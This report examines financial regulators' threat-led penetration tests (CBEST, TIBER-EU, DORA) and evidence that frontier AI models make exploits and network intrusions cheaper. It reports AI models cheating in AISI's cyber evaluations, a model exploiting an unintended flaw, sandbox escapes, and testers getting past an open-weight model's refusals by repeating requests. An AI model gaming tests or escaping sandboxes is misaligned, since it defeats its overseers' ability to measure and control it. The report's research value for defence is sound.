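# Threat-led penetration testing of financial firms when AI makes exploits cheap

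## How threat-led penetration tests work and which firms must undergo them

In a threat-led penetration test, hired testers imitate selected real attackers against a firm's live systems, with a regulator overseeing the exercise. Financial regulators use these tests on large banks, insurers and market infrastructures (the exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories through which trades pass). The Bank of England has run the British regime, CBEST, since 2014, together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), its supervisor of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area later produced TIBER-EU, a common framework that authorities across the EU can adopt. The EU then made the tests compulsory for selected firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU)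 2022/2554.

These regimes took shape when a sophisticated attack on a bank required skilled people and a good deal of their time. In *When machines attack*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) conclude that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, reduce the expertise, time and resources that such an attack requires. Whether the tests still suit the attackers depends on details such as who picks the attacker to imitate, how many weeks the testers get, and how many years pass between tests. Most of these details are in a handful of official texts.

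### Flaws, teams and kinds of test

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to gain access or cause harm. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, and someone may manage only one of them. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists.

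The red team plays the attacker. The blue team is the firm's own defenders, who do not know that a test is under way. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and manages it. In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together.

Firms already tested their security before threat-led tests were introduced, mostly by two cheaper methods. In a vulnerability scan, software checks a firm's systems for catalogued flaws. In an ordinary penetration test, a person tries to break into a particular system, usually with the knowledge of the people who run it. A scan might report that a server lacks a patch, and a penetration tester might show that an outsider can take the server over. A red team would try to get from that server to the payment system without anyone noticing. The European Commission's technical standard for DORA's tests, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*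 (2025), makes a similar distinction. It says that conventional tests examine flaws, often in a single system in isolation, while a threat-led test covers the firm's people, processes and technology together.

A firm that must run threat-led tests does so in addition to cheaper kinds of test. Article 24 of DORA (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law) requires all but the smallest firms to run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical function. A critical function is a service whose failure would harm customers or financial stability. DORA's own term is "critical or important function", and UK regulators use "important business service". Under Article 25, the yearly tests can include scans and ordinary penetration tests.

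### Which firms must take part

DORA covers most of the EU's financial sector, but only a much smaller group of firms must undergo threat-led tests. Under Article 26, authorities choose these firms based on their effect on the rest of the sector, any financial stability concerns, and their exposure to IT risk.

The Commission has turned those factors into a default list. It includes banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or nationally. It also includes all central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and seller in a trade, and all central securities depositories, which record who owns which securities. Payment institutions are on the list if they handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Trading venues are on it if they have the largest national share of trading in a type of instrument, or more than 5% of turnover across the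 EU. Insurers must meet two sets of conditions. The first includes premiums above €1.5 billion and technical provisions (money set aside for future claims) above €10 billion. The second requires them to pass one of several higher thresholds, such as premiums above €3 billion.

An authority can exempt a listed firm if the risk does not justify a test. It can also require a test from a firm whose type is not on the list, and the Commission names crypto-asset companies as one group to watch.

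The ECB is the testing authority for the largest banks in the euro area ("significant institutions"). It issued a guide for them on 21 November 2025. The ECB chose TIBER-EU to carry out the DORA tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

CBEST has no thresholds for deciding which firms to test. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 edition of the guide for participating firms, the PRA and the FCA regularly agree a list of firms to approach, in line with their supervisory strategy. They may also ask for a test after an incident, and a firm can request one itself. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the regulators' annual anonymised digest of findings, draws on only 13 assessments.

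### From the letter to the scenarios

A DORA test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm has three months to reply with a project plan, the name of the control team lead, and a code name for the exercise. It has six months from the notification to deliver the scope document. The document lists all of the firm's critical functions, gives a reason for each one the firm proposes to leave out, and names the systems behind each one it includes, noting any that a supplier runs. For each system, it also outlines the "flags", the objectives that the red team will try to reach. The firm's management body approves the document, and then the authority does.

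Under DORA, the firm proposes which functions to test and the authority validates the choice, whereas in CBEST the regulator first names the important business services and the firm then identifies the key systems that support them.

From this point, only the control team and the management body may know about the test within the firm. The Commission wants the control team kept as small as possible, because defenders who expect a test will be more alert than usual.

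The firm then hires two sets of outsiders, one to gather intelligence and one to attack. The Commission requires staff at both to have a minimum number of years of experience. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. A firm that cannot find such people may hire others only in exceptional circumstances, with measures to offset the risk. Significant banks must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but Article 26 requires them to use external testers every three tests, and the intelligence provider must always be external. In Britain, both providers need CBEST accreditation, and an industry body called CREST certifies the individuals.

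The threat intelligence provider now studies the firm as an attacker would. This takes about four weeks in the TIBER-EU tests from which the Commission drew its figures, and about ten weeks in CBEST. The provider looks for leaked passwords, exposed or outdated software, and what employees have posted about their jobs. It also studies who might want to harm the firm, why, and how those attackers usually work. It combines these findings in a threat intelligence report.

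That report provides the scenarios, which describe the attacker the red team will imitate, what that attacker wants and how it operates. Under DORA, the report must include one scenario involving a loss of service, one involving the corruption of data and one involving the exposure of confidential information. The leader of the control team selects at least three scenarios, at most one of which may depart from the intelligence and portray a forward-looking or even fictional threat.

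The Bank of England keeps its scenarios closer to the evidence. Each is a fictional story that draws on real attacks, and the intelligence provider concentrates on what is probable rather than what is theoretically possible. The provider must always consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers. The Bank acknowledges that real attackers may spend months preparing and ignore the law, while the provider has a few weeks and must obey it. To narrow the gap, the firm gives the provider a business and technical overview of the systems in scope and details of recent incidents.

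### The attack

The red team writes a plan based on the scenarios and begins the attack once the control team and the authority have approved it. Article 26 requires the attack to take place on live production systems. CBEST does too, except where there are legal or ethical obstacles. Testing a copy of the bank's network would be safer, but the copy would lack the bank's real staff, misconfigurations and blue team.

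According to the Commission, this active phase must last at least 12 weeks under DORA, and its length should increase with the scope of the test and the size and complexity of the firm. The Bank of England gives about 14 weeks for the corresponding phase of CBEST, including the planning beforehand and the review afterwards, but warns firms against treating that figure as a fixed plan.

The red team's schedule divides the attack into getting in, moving through the firm's systems, and acting on the target before getting out. Testers report at least weekly to the control team and to the authority's test managers. Because testers work on live systems, they can crash a server or expose customer data. The rules therefore forbid them to destroy equipment without authorisation, access systems outside the scope, or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The leader of the control team can suspend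 the exercise. CBEST testers may stop once a destructive attack would be possible, and some attacks, such as flooding a service with traffic or entering a building, may fall outside the test.

When the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a leg-up, which is help such as access or information that lets the testers move on to the next stage. The Commission allows this where the testers cannot advance on their own, including for lack of time or resources, and no other reasonable alternative exists. The testers' plan sets out possible leg-ups in advance, with deadlines for providing them. The Bank of England calls the practice "de-chaining" and requires the regulator's agreement and a note in the final report. Without leg-ups, a red team that could not get past a firm's outer defences would leave the inner ones untested.

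If the blue team detects the intrusion, the control team must find a way to continue without revealing the test, and the authority must approve it. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team may continue together in what the Commission calls limited purple teaming. In one version, the defenders catch the testers, release them and let them resume. Days spent in limited purple teaming still count towards the twelve weeks.

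### Replay, repair and attestation

When the active phase ends, the control team's leader tells the blue team about the test. The red team has four weeks to submit its report, which covers the flags it reached and missed, the paths it tried, the leg-ups it received and the vulnerabilities it found. The blue team then writes its own report, matching each step of the attack against what it detected and what its logs recorded.

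The two teams must replay the attack together, step by step, within ten weeks of the end of testing. They also hold a purple-teaming exercise on subjects they choose together, which can include scenarios the red team did not have time to complete. The stages in the Bank of England's CBEST guide do not include a replay. Instead, the red team interviews the firm's security staff, scores their ability to detect and respond to attacks, and presents its results at a workshop with the regulator. The testers also say at the workshop what else they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

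Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, a firm under DORA has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a remediation plan for the weaknesses the test exposed. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, a proposed fix with its priority and expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risk of not fixing it. The Commission sets a deadline for the plan but not for the repairs. British supervisors follow up for six to twelve months or longer. The Bank of England stresses that CBEST is not a pass-or-fail test.

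After a DORA test, the authority issues an attestation, which certifies that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the result without repeating the test. The attestation must include the dates, the functions covered, the number of days of active testing, whether the firm used its own testers, and a list of the documents that the authority examined, but it need not include how well the defences held up.

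The Bank of England's indicative phases for a CBEST test (six weeks to start, ten for intelligence, 14 for testing and four to close) add up to 34 weeks, but the average test takes nine to twelve months. Under DORA, a firm that used its full six months for scoping, the usual four weeks for intelligence, the minimum twelve weeks for the attack and all the time allowed by every later deadline would finish about 60 weeks after the notification, not counting the time the authority takes for approvals. The intelligence behind a scenario can therefore be most of a year old by the time the firm commits to its repairs.

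### The regimes compared

DORA's tests and TIBER-EU use the same method but differ in legal force. The Commission drafted its standard to mirror TIBER-EU, and firms may follow that framework wherever it is consistent with the law. DORA creates the duty to test, whereas TIBER-EU is guidance that authorities "are encouraged to adopt and implement", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025).

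The UK regulators introduced STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector) in 2024 as a lighter counterpart to CBEST, to bring the same kind of test to a wider range of firms. In STAR-FS, the firm leads the exercise itself.

| Regime | Who undergoes the test | Compulsory? | Who supervises | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | UK banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures that the regulators select | The regulators decide; a firm may also ask for one | Bank of England, PRA and FCA | No fixed interval |
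| STAR-FS | A wider range of UK financial firms | No; the regulators encourage it | The firm leads, in contact with its supervisor | When the firm takes the initiative |
| TIBER-EU | Firms that an adopting authority selects | Not by itself | The adopting authority | At least every three years where the test serves DORA |
| DORA | Systemically important banks, central counterparties, securities depositories, and the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers in the EU | Yes, unless the authority releases the firm | A national authority, or the ECB for significant banks | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |

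Article 26 sets the three-year interval, but an authority may ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on the firm's risk profile and circumstances.

Outside Europe, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority oversees iCAST (Intelligence-led Cyber Attack Simulation Testing), and Australia's Council of Financial Regulators oversees CORIE (Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises).

### The rules in December 2026

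No published amendment to CBEST, TIBER-EU or DORA's testing rules was made because of AI. The last revision of TIBER-EU, on 11 February 2025, was to align it with DORA (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). The Commission's standard, which the EU published in June 2025, had not been amended a year later, and DORA itself had not been amended as of July 2026. In May 2026 the Bank of England was still using the 2024 edition of its CBEST guide. These dates don't cover the autumn of 2026, so a very recent change is possible.

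On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. They judged that current models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They told firms to make sure that boards understand the threat, to find and repair more vulnerabilities more quickly, to watch their suppliers and open-source software, and to prepare for rapid recovery. According to a footnote, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". It does not mention CBEST or any other threat-led testing, and nothing in it would have changed a CBEST due the following month.

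The British approach is typical. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed the responses of financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions and found them reinforcing existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience instead of writing regimes specific to AI. Authorities mostly asked for familiar measures, such as patching, access control and recovery plans, at a faster pace. The ECB wrote to bank chief executives. Germany's regulator, BaFin, set up a division to carry out short, targeted IT inspections. Only the Hong Kong entry in the survey involves a new testing framework, which the Monetary Authority is developing with the industry to strengthen banks' response and recovery. The paper gives its authors' views and not those of the BIS. It draws largely on circulars, speeches and open letters, so it would not include a supervisor's private request that a bank test a year early.

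That kind of quiet change is possible because the rules leave authorities a fair amount of discretion. Under DORA, an authority can shorten the interval between a given firm's tests, and it can insist on more than twelve weeks of testing as a condition of approving a plan. The intelligence provider must already analyse technological trends, and one scenario may portray an attacker not yet seen in practice. A DORA test can therefore simulate an attacker equipped with a frontier model without any new law, provided the control team leader selects that scenario and the authority approves it.

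## What it now costs to find and use a software flaw

An attack on a bank through a software flaw has several separate costs. Someone has to find the flaw, and someone has to turn it into an exploit that works against the versions and settings the bank runs. The attackers then have to get in, move from the first machine they reach to the ones that matter without the blue team noticing, and turn that position into money, stolen data or disruption. When a single skilled team did all of this, there was little reason to estimate the cost of each stage separately. AI has cut some of these costs far more than others, and researchers have measured some closely and others barely at all.

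Public tests of AI models have most often measured finding flaws and building exploits. The next most common subject is moving through a network, mainly in simulations built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Those simulations start after the attacker has gained a foothold, so they reveal little about getting in. The main public tests also stop before the attacker has made any money. None of them includes getting a stolen payment out of the banking system, for instance.

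### Finding a flaw

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026 and reported that it was better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). More detailed results exist for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and classed as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level instruction alone.

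OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long experiments. The company's security experts gave the model a few ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel (its core), and told it to break both. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser that used previously unreported vulnerabilities. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Breaking the kernel took at most 12 hours.

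In both experiments Astra had the source code, which attackers often lack for the commercial software that banks buy. Missing source code is also becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI gave Astra 262 compiled programs without their source code and asked it to work out how they functioned. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them when allowed four attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 68.7%.

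Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models with their developers, used targets closer to what a firm would have installed. The 226 challenges behind the main result in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* involve current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges Irregular graded easy (14% for Sol), 30% on the medium ones (15% for Sol) and 39% on the hard ones (17% for Sol). Neither model solved any in the top grade. Astra's discoveries included a zero-day in a widely deployed open-source database that would let anyone able to reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands there and read the data.

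Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which seems at odds with OpenAI's browser and kernel results. The targets differed, and OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work on one target for hours or days, which may explain part of the discrepancy. OpenAI's experiments are probably the better guide for a bank facing a patient attacker.

Outside the laboratory, the number of known flaws is growing faster. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), reports that the US government's public catalogue gained about seven critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April. The researchers warn that the catalogue also grows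 with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws. Their last period covers only seven weeks.

They mention in a footnote that most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are reducing their payments. This is a more direct sign of falling costs, since one would expect payments to fall if flaws had become easier to find. However, the footnote relies on a security company's blog post.

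### Turning it into an exploit

AI models' ability to find software flaws and their ability to exploit them have not improved at the same rate. Anthropic had its models look for vulnerabilities in about 830 places across 228 open-source projects, without telling them anything about the flaws. Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, got some result in 79.4% of them, and the stronger Claude Mythos 5 did so in 80%. But Mythos 5 built 13 complete exploits, while Opus 5 built four. The older Opus 4.8 got a result in 38.5% and built none. An attacker with Opus 5 would therefore find about as many flaws as one with Mythos 5 but could exploit fewer of them.

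When Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Academic researchers soon produced two harder ones. One of them, ExploitGym, came from the University of California, Berkeley, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 869 real vulnerabilities, of which 502 are in ordinary programs, 186 in the Linux kernel and 181 in the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages.

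For each vulnerability, the model receives the program's source code and an input that triggers the vulnerability. It must develop an attack that runs unauthorized code on the target and retrieves a secret value. Partial progress earns no credit. An AI judge then checks that the attack used the intended vulnerability, because models sometimes reach the secret through a different one.

OpenAI reports that Astra beat Sol on ExploitGym while using fewer tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that developers charge for. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested also judged the results, which could have inflated its score. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which it says substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

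Anthropic's test on Firefox shows the improvement most clearly. Each model received 50 kinds of crash from Firefox 147, which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148, and made 250 attempts to turn them into exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 131 times and Mythos 5 221 times. Mythos 5's total doesn't mean it found 221 ways to take over a computer, because several attempts could exploit the same flaw and the test left out the outer protections that surround the tested code in a real browser.

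ExploitBench, the other new benchmark, covers 41 vulnerabilities in the same part of Chrome. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model's training data probably included information about old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI then built a second set of only vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this set, and it found and used two zero-days.

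Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw, so they don't measure the work of discovering one. An attacker can skip that work by reading the same vulnerability notices and patches as the bank, and can use a published flaw until the bank applies the patch. This omission therefore matters less for a bank than it may seem. The benchmarks also omit the work of finding out which of a bank's many systems has the flaw and whether an outsider can reach it.

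### Moving through the network

AISI calls its simulated networks "cyber ranges". They contain weaknesses common in real firms, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from a first foothold to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

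The most recent published results are for Opus 5. AISI tested an early version before the model's release in July 2026, and it completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. Two months earlier, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six of ten for Mythos Preview and three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models released at the end of 2025 had completed only 34% of the range on average, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. On 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no range results for models released since September, although developers sometimes publish AISI's results themselves, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.

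Two other ranges have proved harder. "Doing Life" resembles The Last Ones but has some basic security: antivirus software on every machine, no outdated network protocols, and signed traffic that nobody can alter in transit. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Attempts completed |
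|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network with about 20 machines; 32 steps | No active defenders | Opus 5: 8 of 10; Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | A similar network; 23 steps | Basic security settings and antivirus, but no active defenders | None by any model; Opus 5 reached step 22 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system; 7 steps | No active defenders | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; none by any other model |

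AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside them. AISI had good reason to limit its conclusion to such networks. In the ranges, nobody watches the network, no security software responds to the intruder, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also planted a path to the target, so the model can search on the assumption that one exists. A large bank has far more than 20 machines, and an attacker there might find no complete path. A threat-led test also largely concerns how the blue team detects and responds to an intruder, and the ranges have no blue team.

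Irregular's CyScenarioBench partly fills this gap. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and include monitoring that reacts to the attacker and simulated employees with varying security awareness. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Astra now succeeds in 59% of attempts on average, against 27% for Sol, and has solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On nine scenarios that Anthropic used, Mythos 5 averaged 47% and Opus 5 averaged 33.7%. In these simulations, responsive defences have slowed the models but not stopped them.

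Other weaknesses in the tests can make the scores too high or too low. AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a success does not always demonstrate the skill being tested. AISI also caps the number of tokens a model can use, whereas attackers set their own limit. It found that recent models would probably get further on its ranges with more than 100 million tokens.

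### The price of one attempt

In the BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues assume that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, which is also AISI's limit for one attempt at a range. They estimate that this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview at mid-2026 cloud prices, depending on how much of the total is text the model writes, which costs more than text it reads. Models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Opus 4.8 would cost about a fifth as much. With still cheaper models, such as Grok or the Chinese model DeepSeek, the cost could be as low as $50 to $100.

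These estimates cover only the tokens for a single run. They leave out the people who choose the target and direct the model, the computers used to launch the attack, any payment for initial access to the target, and the cost of failed attempts. If Mythos Preview completes six attempts in ten and every attempt costs the same, each completed attack costs about $8,300 to $16,700. GPT-5.5 succeeds half as often but costs a fifth as much per attempt, so each completed attack costs about $3,300 to $6,700.

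AISI's figures are much lower. One run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July 2026. The same run would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models. AISI's figures may be lower because an AI agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and developers charge much less for text the model has already processed. An estimate that prices every token as new would then be many times too high.

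The cheapest runs will probably stall before completing an attack. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. The BIS bulletin's $50 to $100 and AISI's $1.19 are therefore the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

A human expert would cost about $5,000 for The Last Ones, assuming a rate of $2,000 a day and AISI's estimate of 20 hours. On the BIS figures, Mythos Preview therefore saves the attacker little or nothing in direct costs. On AISI's figures, an $85 run costs about one-sixtieth as much as the expert. Either way, the attacker no longer has to find and recruit an expert, who may be unwilling, and can run twenty attempts at once. These advantages may matter more than the price. The ESRB similarly warns that attackers who previously could not carry out advanced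 operations will be able to target specific firms on a fairly low budget.

### How quickly the ability improves and spreads

AISI also tracks progress with shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months.

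A CBEST test takes nine to twelve months on average. If the length of the tasks that a model can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, those tasks would become roughly four to six times longer during a test. AISI cautions that the curve is neither a forecast nor a law. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit research group, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

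Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI said it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the tasks are now too short to show where the models begin to fail.

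This matters to a bank only if attackers can use the models. Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent that with safeguards that block harmful requests, but they usually turn these off for the tests, so the published scores are better than an ordinary customer would get. Open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone can download and run them, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

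In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the ranges. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

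Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, provides some early evidence. AISI tested it with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The gap was wider in exploit building, where Kimi K3 produced no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models averaged 20. So an open-weight model could sometimes get through a weakly defended network by itself, but it could not yet build the hardest exploits.

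Developers may find it hard to keep this ability out of their models. Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that the model's skill at them probably comes from general improvements in capability.

### Was finding flaws ever the expensive part?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That should not reassure banks, since it means that two companies had such a model instead of one. A more serious objection is that finding flaws was never the main cost of an attack. Attackers have long had more flaws than they could use, so a machine that finds thousands more helps them little.

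Attackers exploit only a small share of the vulnerabilities in the public catalogue, although it was gaining about ten critical ones a day for years before Mythos Preview appeared. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, they would probably have used more of those already listed.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The ESRB warns that such models could turn up so many critical flaws that they overload firms' processes for managing vulnerabilities, and that some open-source projects cannot update their software as fast as flaws are found. For defenders, at least, the main limit seems to be the labour needed to repair flaws.

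The small share of flaws that attackers exploit is limited reassurance. If that share stays the same while the number of critical flaws recorded each day almost doubles, as it did in the spring of 2026, attackers end up exploiting almost twice as many. Counts of exploited flaws also miss attacks that nobody has noticed. A bank needs to know whether attackers can exploit a flaw in its own systems, which the worldwide share does not show. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

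The objection also addresses only the work of finding flaws. It would be strong if AI could do nothing else, which was roughly true of older scanning software. But the models that found the flaws also turned them into exploits, and in AISI's ranges they moved all the way through a network. The ESRB expects attackers to use AI to combine minor flaws into a serious attack, adapt an exploit to a particular institution, and move from machine to machine after getting in. Most flaws may even have gone unexploited because each exploit took an expert days or weeks, in which case the share exploited should begin to rise as that work takes less time.

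The objection is stronger for the costs that remain. Many breaches begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, and a better exploit makes little difference to those. There is also little sign that AI has made it cheaper to stay hidden. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate set of short challenges. Astra scored 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with Sol's 85%, and 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with Sol's 94%. In evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The set contained only 22 challenges, so the evasion scores rest on a few of them. Even so, Astra improved sharply on Sol at almost everything else but barely improved in evasion, which is the skill a red team needs most against an alert blue team.

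Profiting from an attack has received less attention than any other stage. A thief who takes control of a bank's payment system must still move the money through accounts that other banks can freeze, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can do this. OpenAI nonetheless includes a major intrusion into international financial systems, with losses in the billions, among the three catastrophic scenarios it uses to design Astra's safeguards. Some attackers would have no money to move, such as a state that wanted to stop a country's payments for a few days.

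## What testers find, and how real attackers get in

Cheaper exploits make a large difference to a threat-led test only if a shortage of exploits was holding attackers back. The published results suggest that red teams have mostly managed without exploits. They get through banks by deceiving employees, collecting passwords left in shared folders, and using accounts with more rights than they need. But figures on real breaches show that exploited software flaws recently became the most common way into organisations of all kinds.

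### Results of the British tests

The Bank of England's digest of CBEST findings for 2025, last updated in January 2026, covers 13 assessments. Regulators counted 469 successful tactics across them, or about 36 per assessment. They sorted these using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, where a tactic is one stage of an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine. The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins.

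The regulators group the weaknesses into five areas:

- Some firms configured their machines inconsistently, left them unpatched, or encrypted stored data poorly.
- Some allowed weak passwords, stored passwords in plain text, or gave administrators and automated accounts too many rights.
- Some had monitoring tools so badly tuned that the blue team missed the early stages of the attack or failed to notice data leaving.
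- Some did not separate critical systems from the rest of the network, or the systems where developers write software from the live ones.
- Some had staff who fell for phishing or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling.

The Bank also describes the methods it saw most often at each stage. Attackers gather employees' names, roles and email addresses from public sources. They often get in through a targeted phishing message or a compromised supplier. They then look for passwords on shared drives or in configuration files, and use them to move between machines with the remote-access tools that the firm's own staff use. None of these methods depends on a newly discovered flaw. The Bank's list isn't exhaustive, though, and testers also exploited unpatched systems, so known flaws played some part.

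It is hard to judge from these findings how well banks are defended. The Bank doesn't publish a pass rate, the number of failed attempts or the firms' names. It does not count how often each way in worked, so "often" could mean five tests or twelve. It also doesn't separate what testers achieved alone from what they achieved with help. It compares firms with a target only on their threat intelligence work, where the firms scored themselves and beat their targets in every category. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* (2025) cites secrecy about individual banks as one reason it is hard to say whether British or American banks are better defended.

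### What recurs from year to year

The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* and *2024 CBEST thematic* cover the same five areas. The table lists the main weaknesses in each edition. Multi-factor authentication means asking for a second proof of identity besides a password.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Insecure or untested configuration; poorly protected data | Inconsistent configuration; unpatched systems | Inconsistent configuration; unpatched systems; poorly encrypted data |
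| Passwords and access rights | Poorly protected administrator accounts; critical servers without multi-factor authentication | Weak or plain-text passwords; excessive rights; missing multi-factor authentication | Weak or plain-text passwords; excessive rights |
| Detection and response | Missing logs; too few specialist staff | Badly tuned tools; unnoticed data theft; failure to contain testers after detecting them | Badly tuned tools; unnoticed data theft |
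| Network | Poorly separated corporate networks | Poorly separated networks, including development from live systems | Poorly separated networks, including development from live systems |
| Staff | Passwords in easily accessible places; revealing job descriptions | Phishing; exposed passwords; revealing job descriptions | Phishing; exposed passwords; revealing job descriptions; lax helpdesks |

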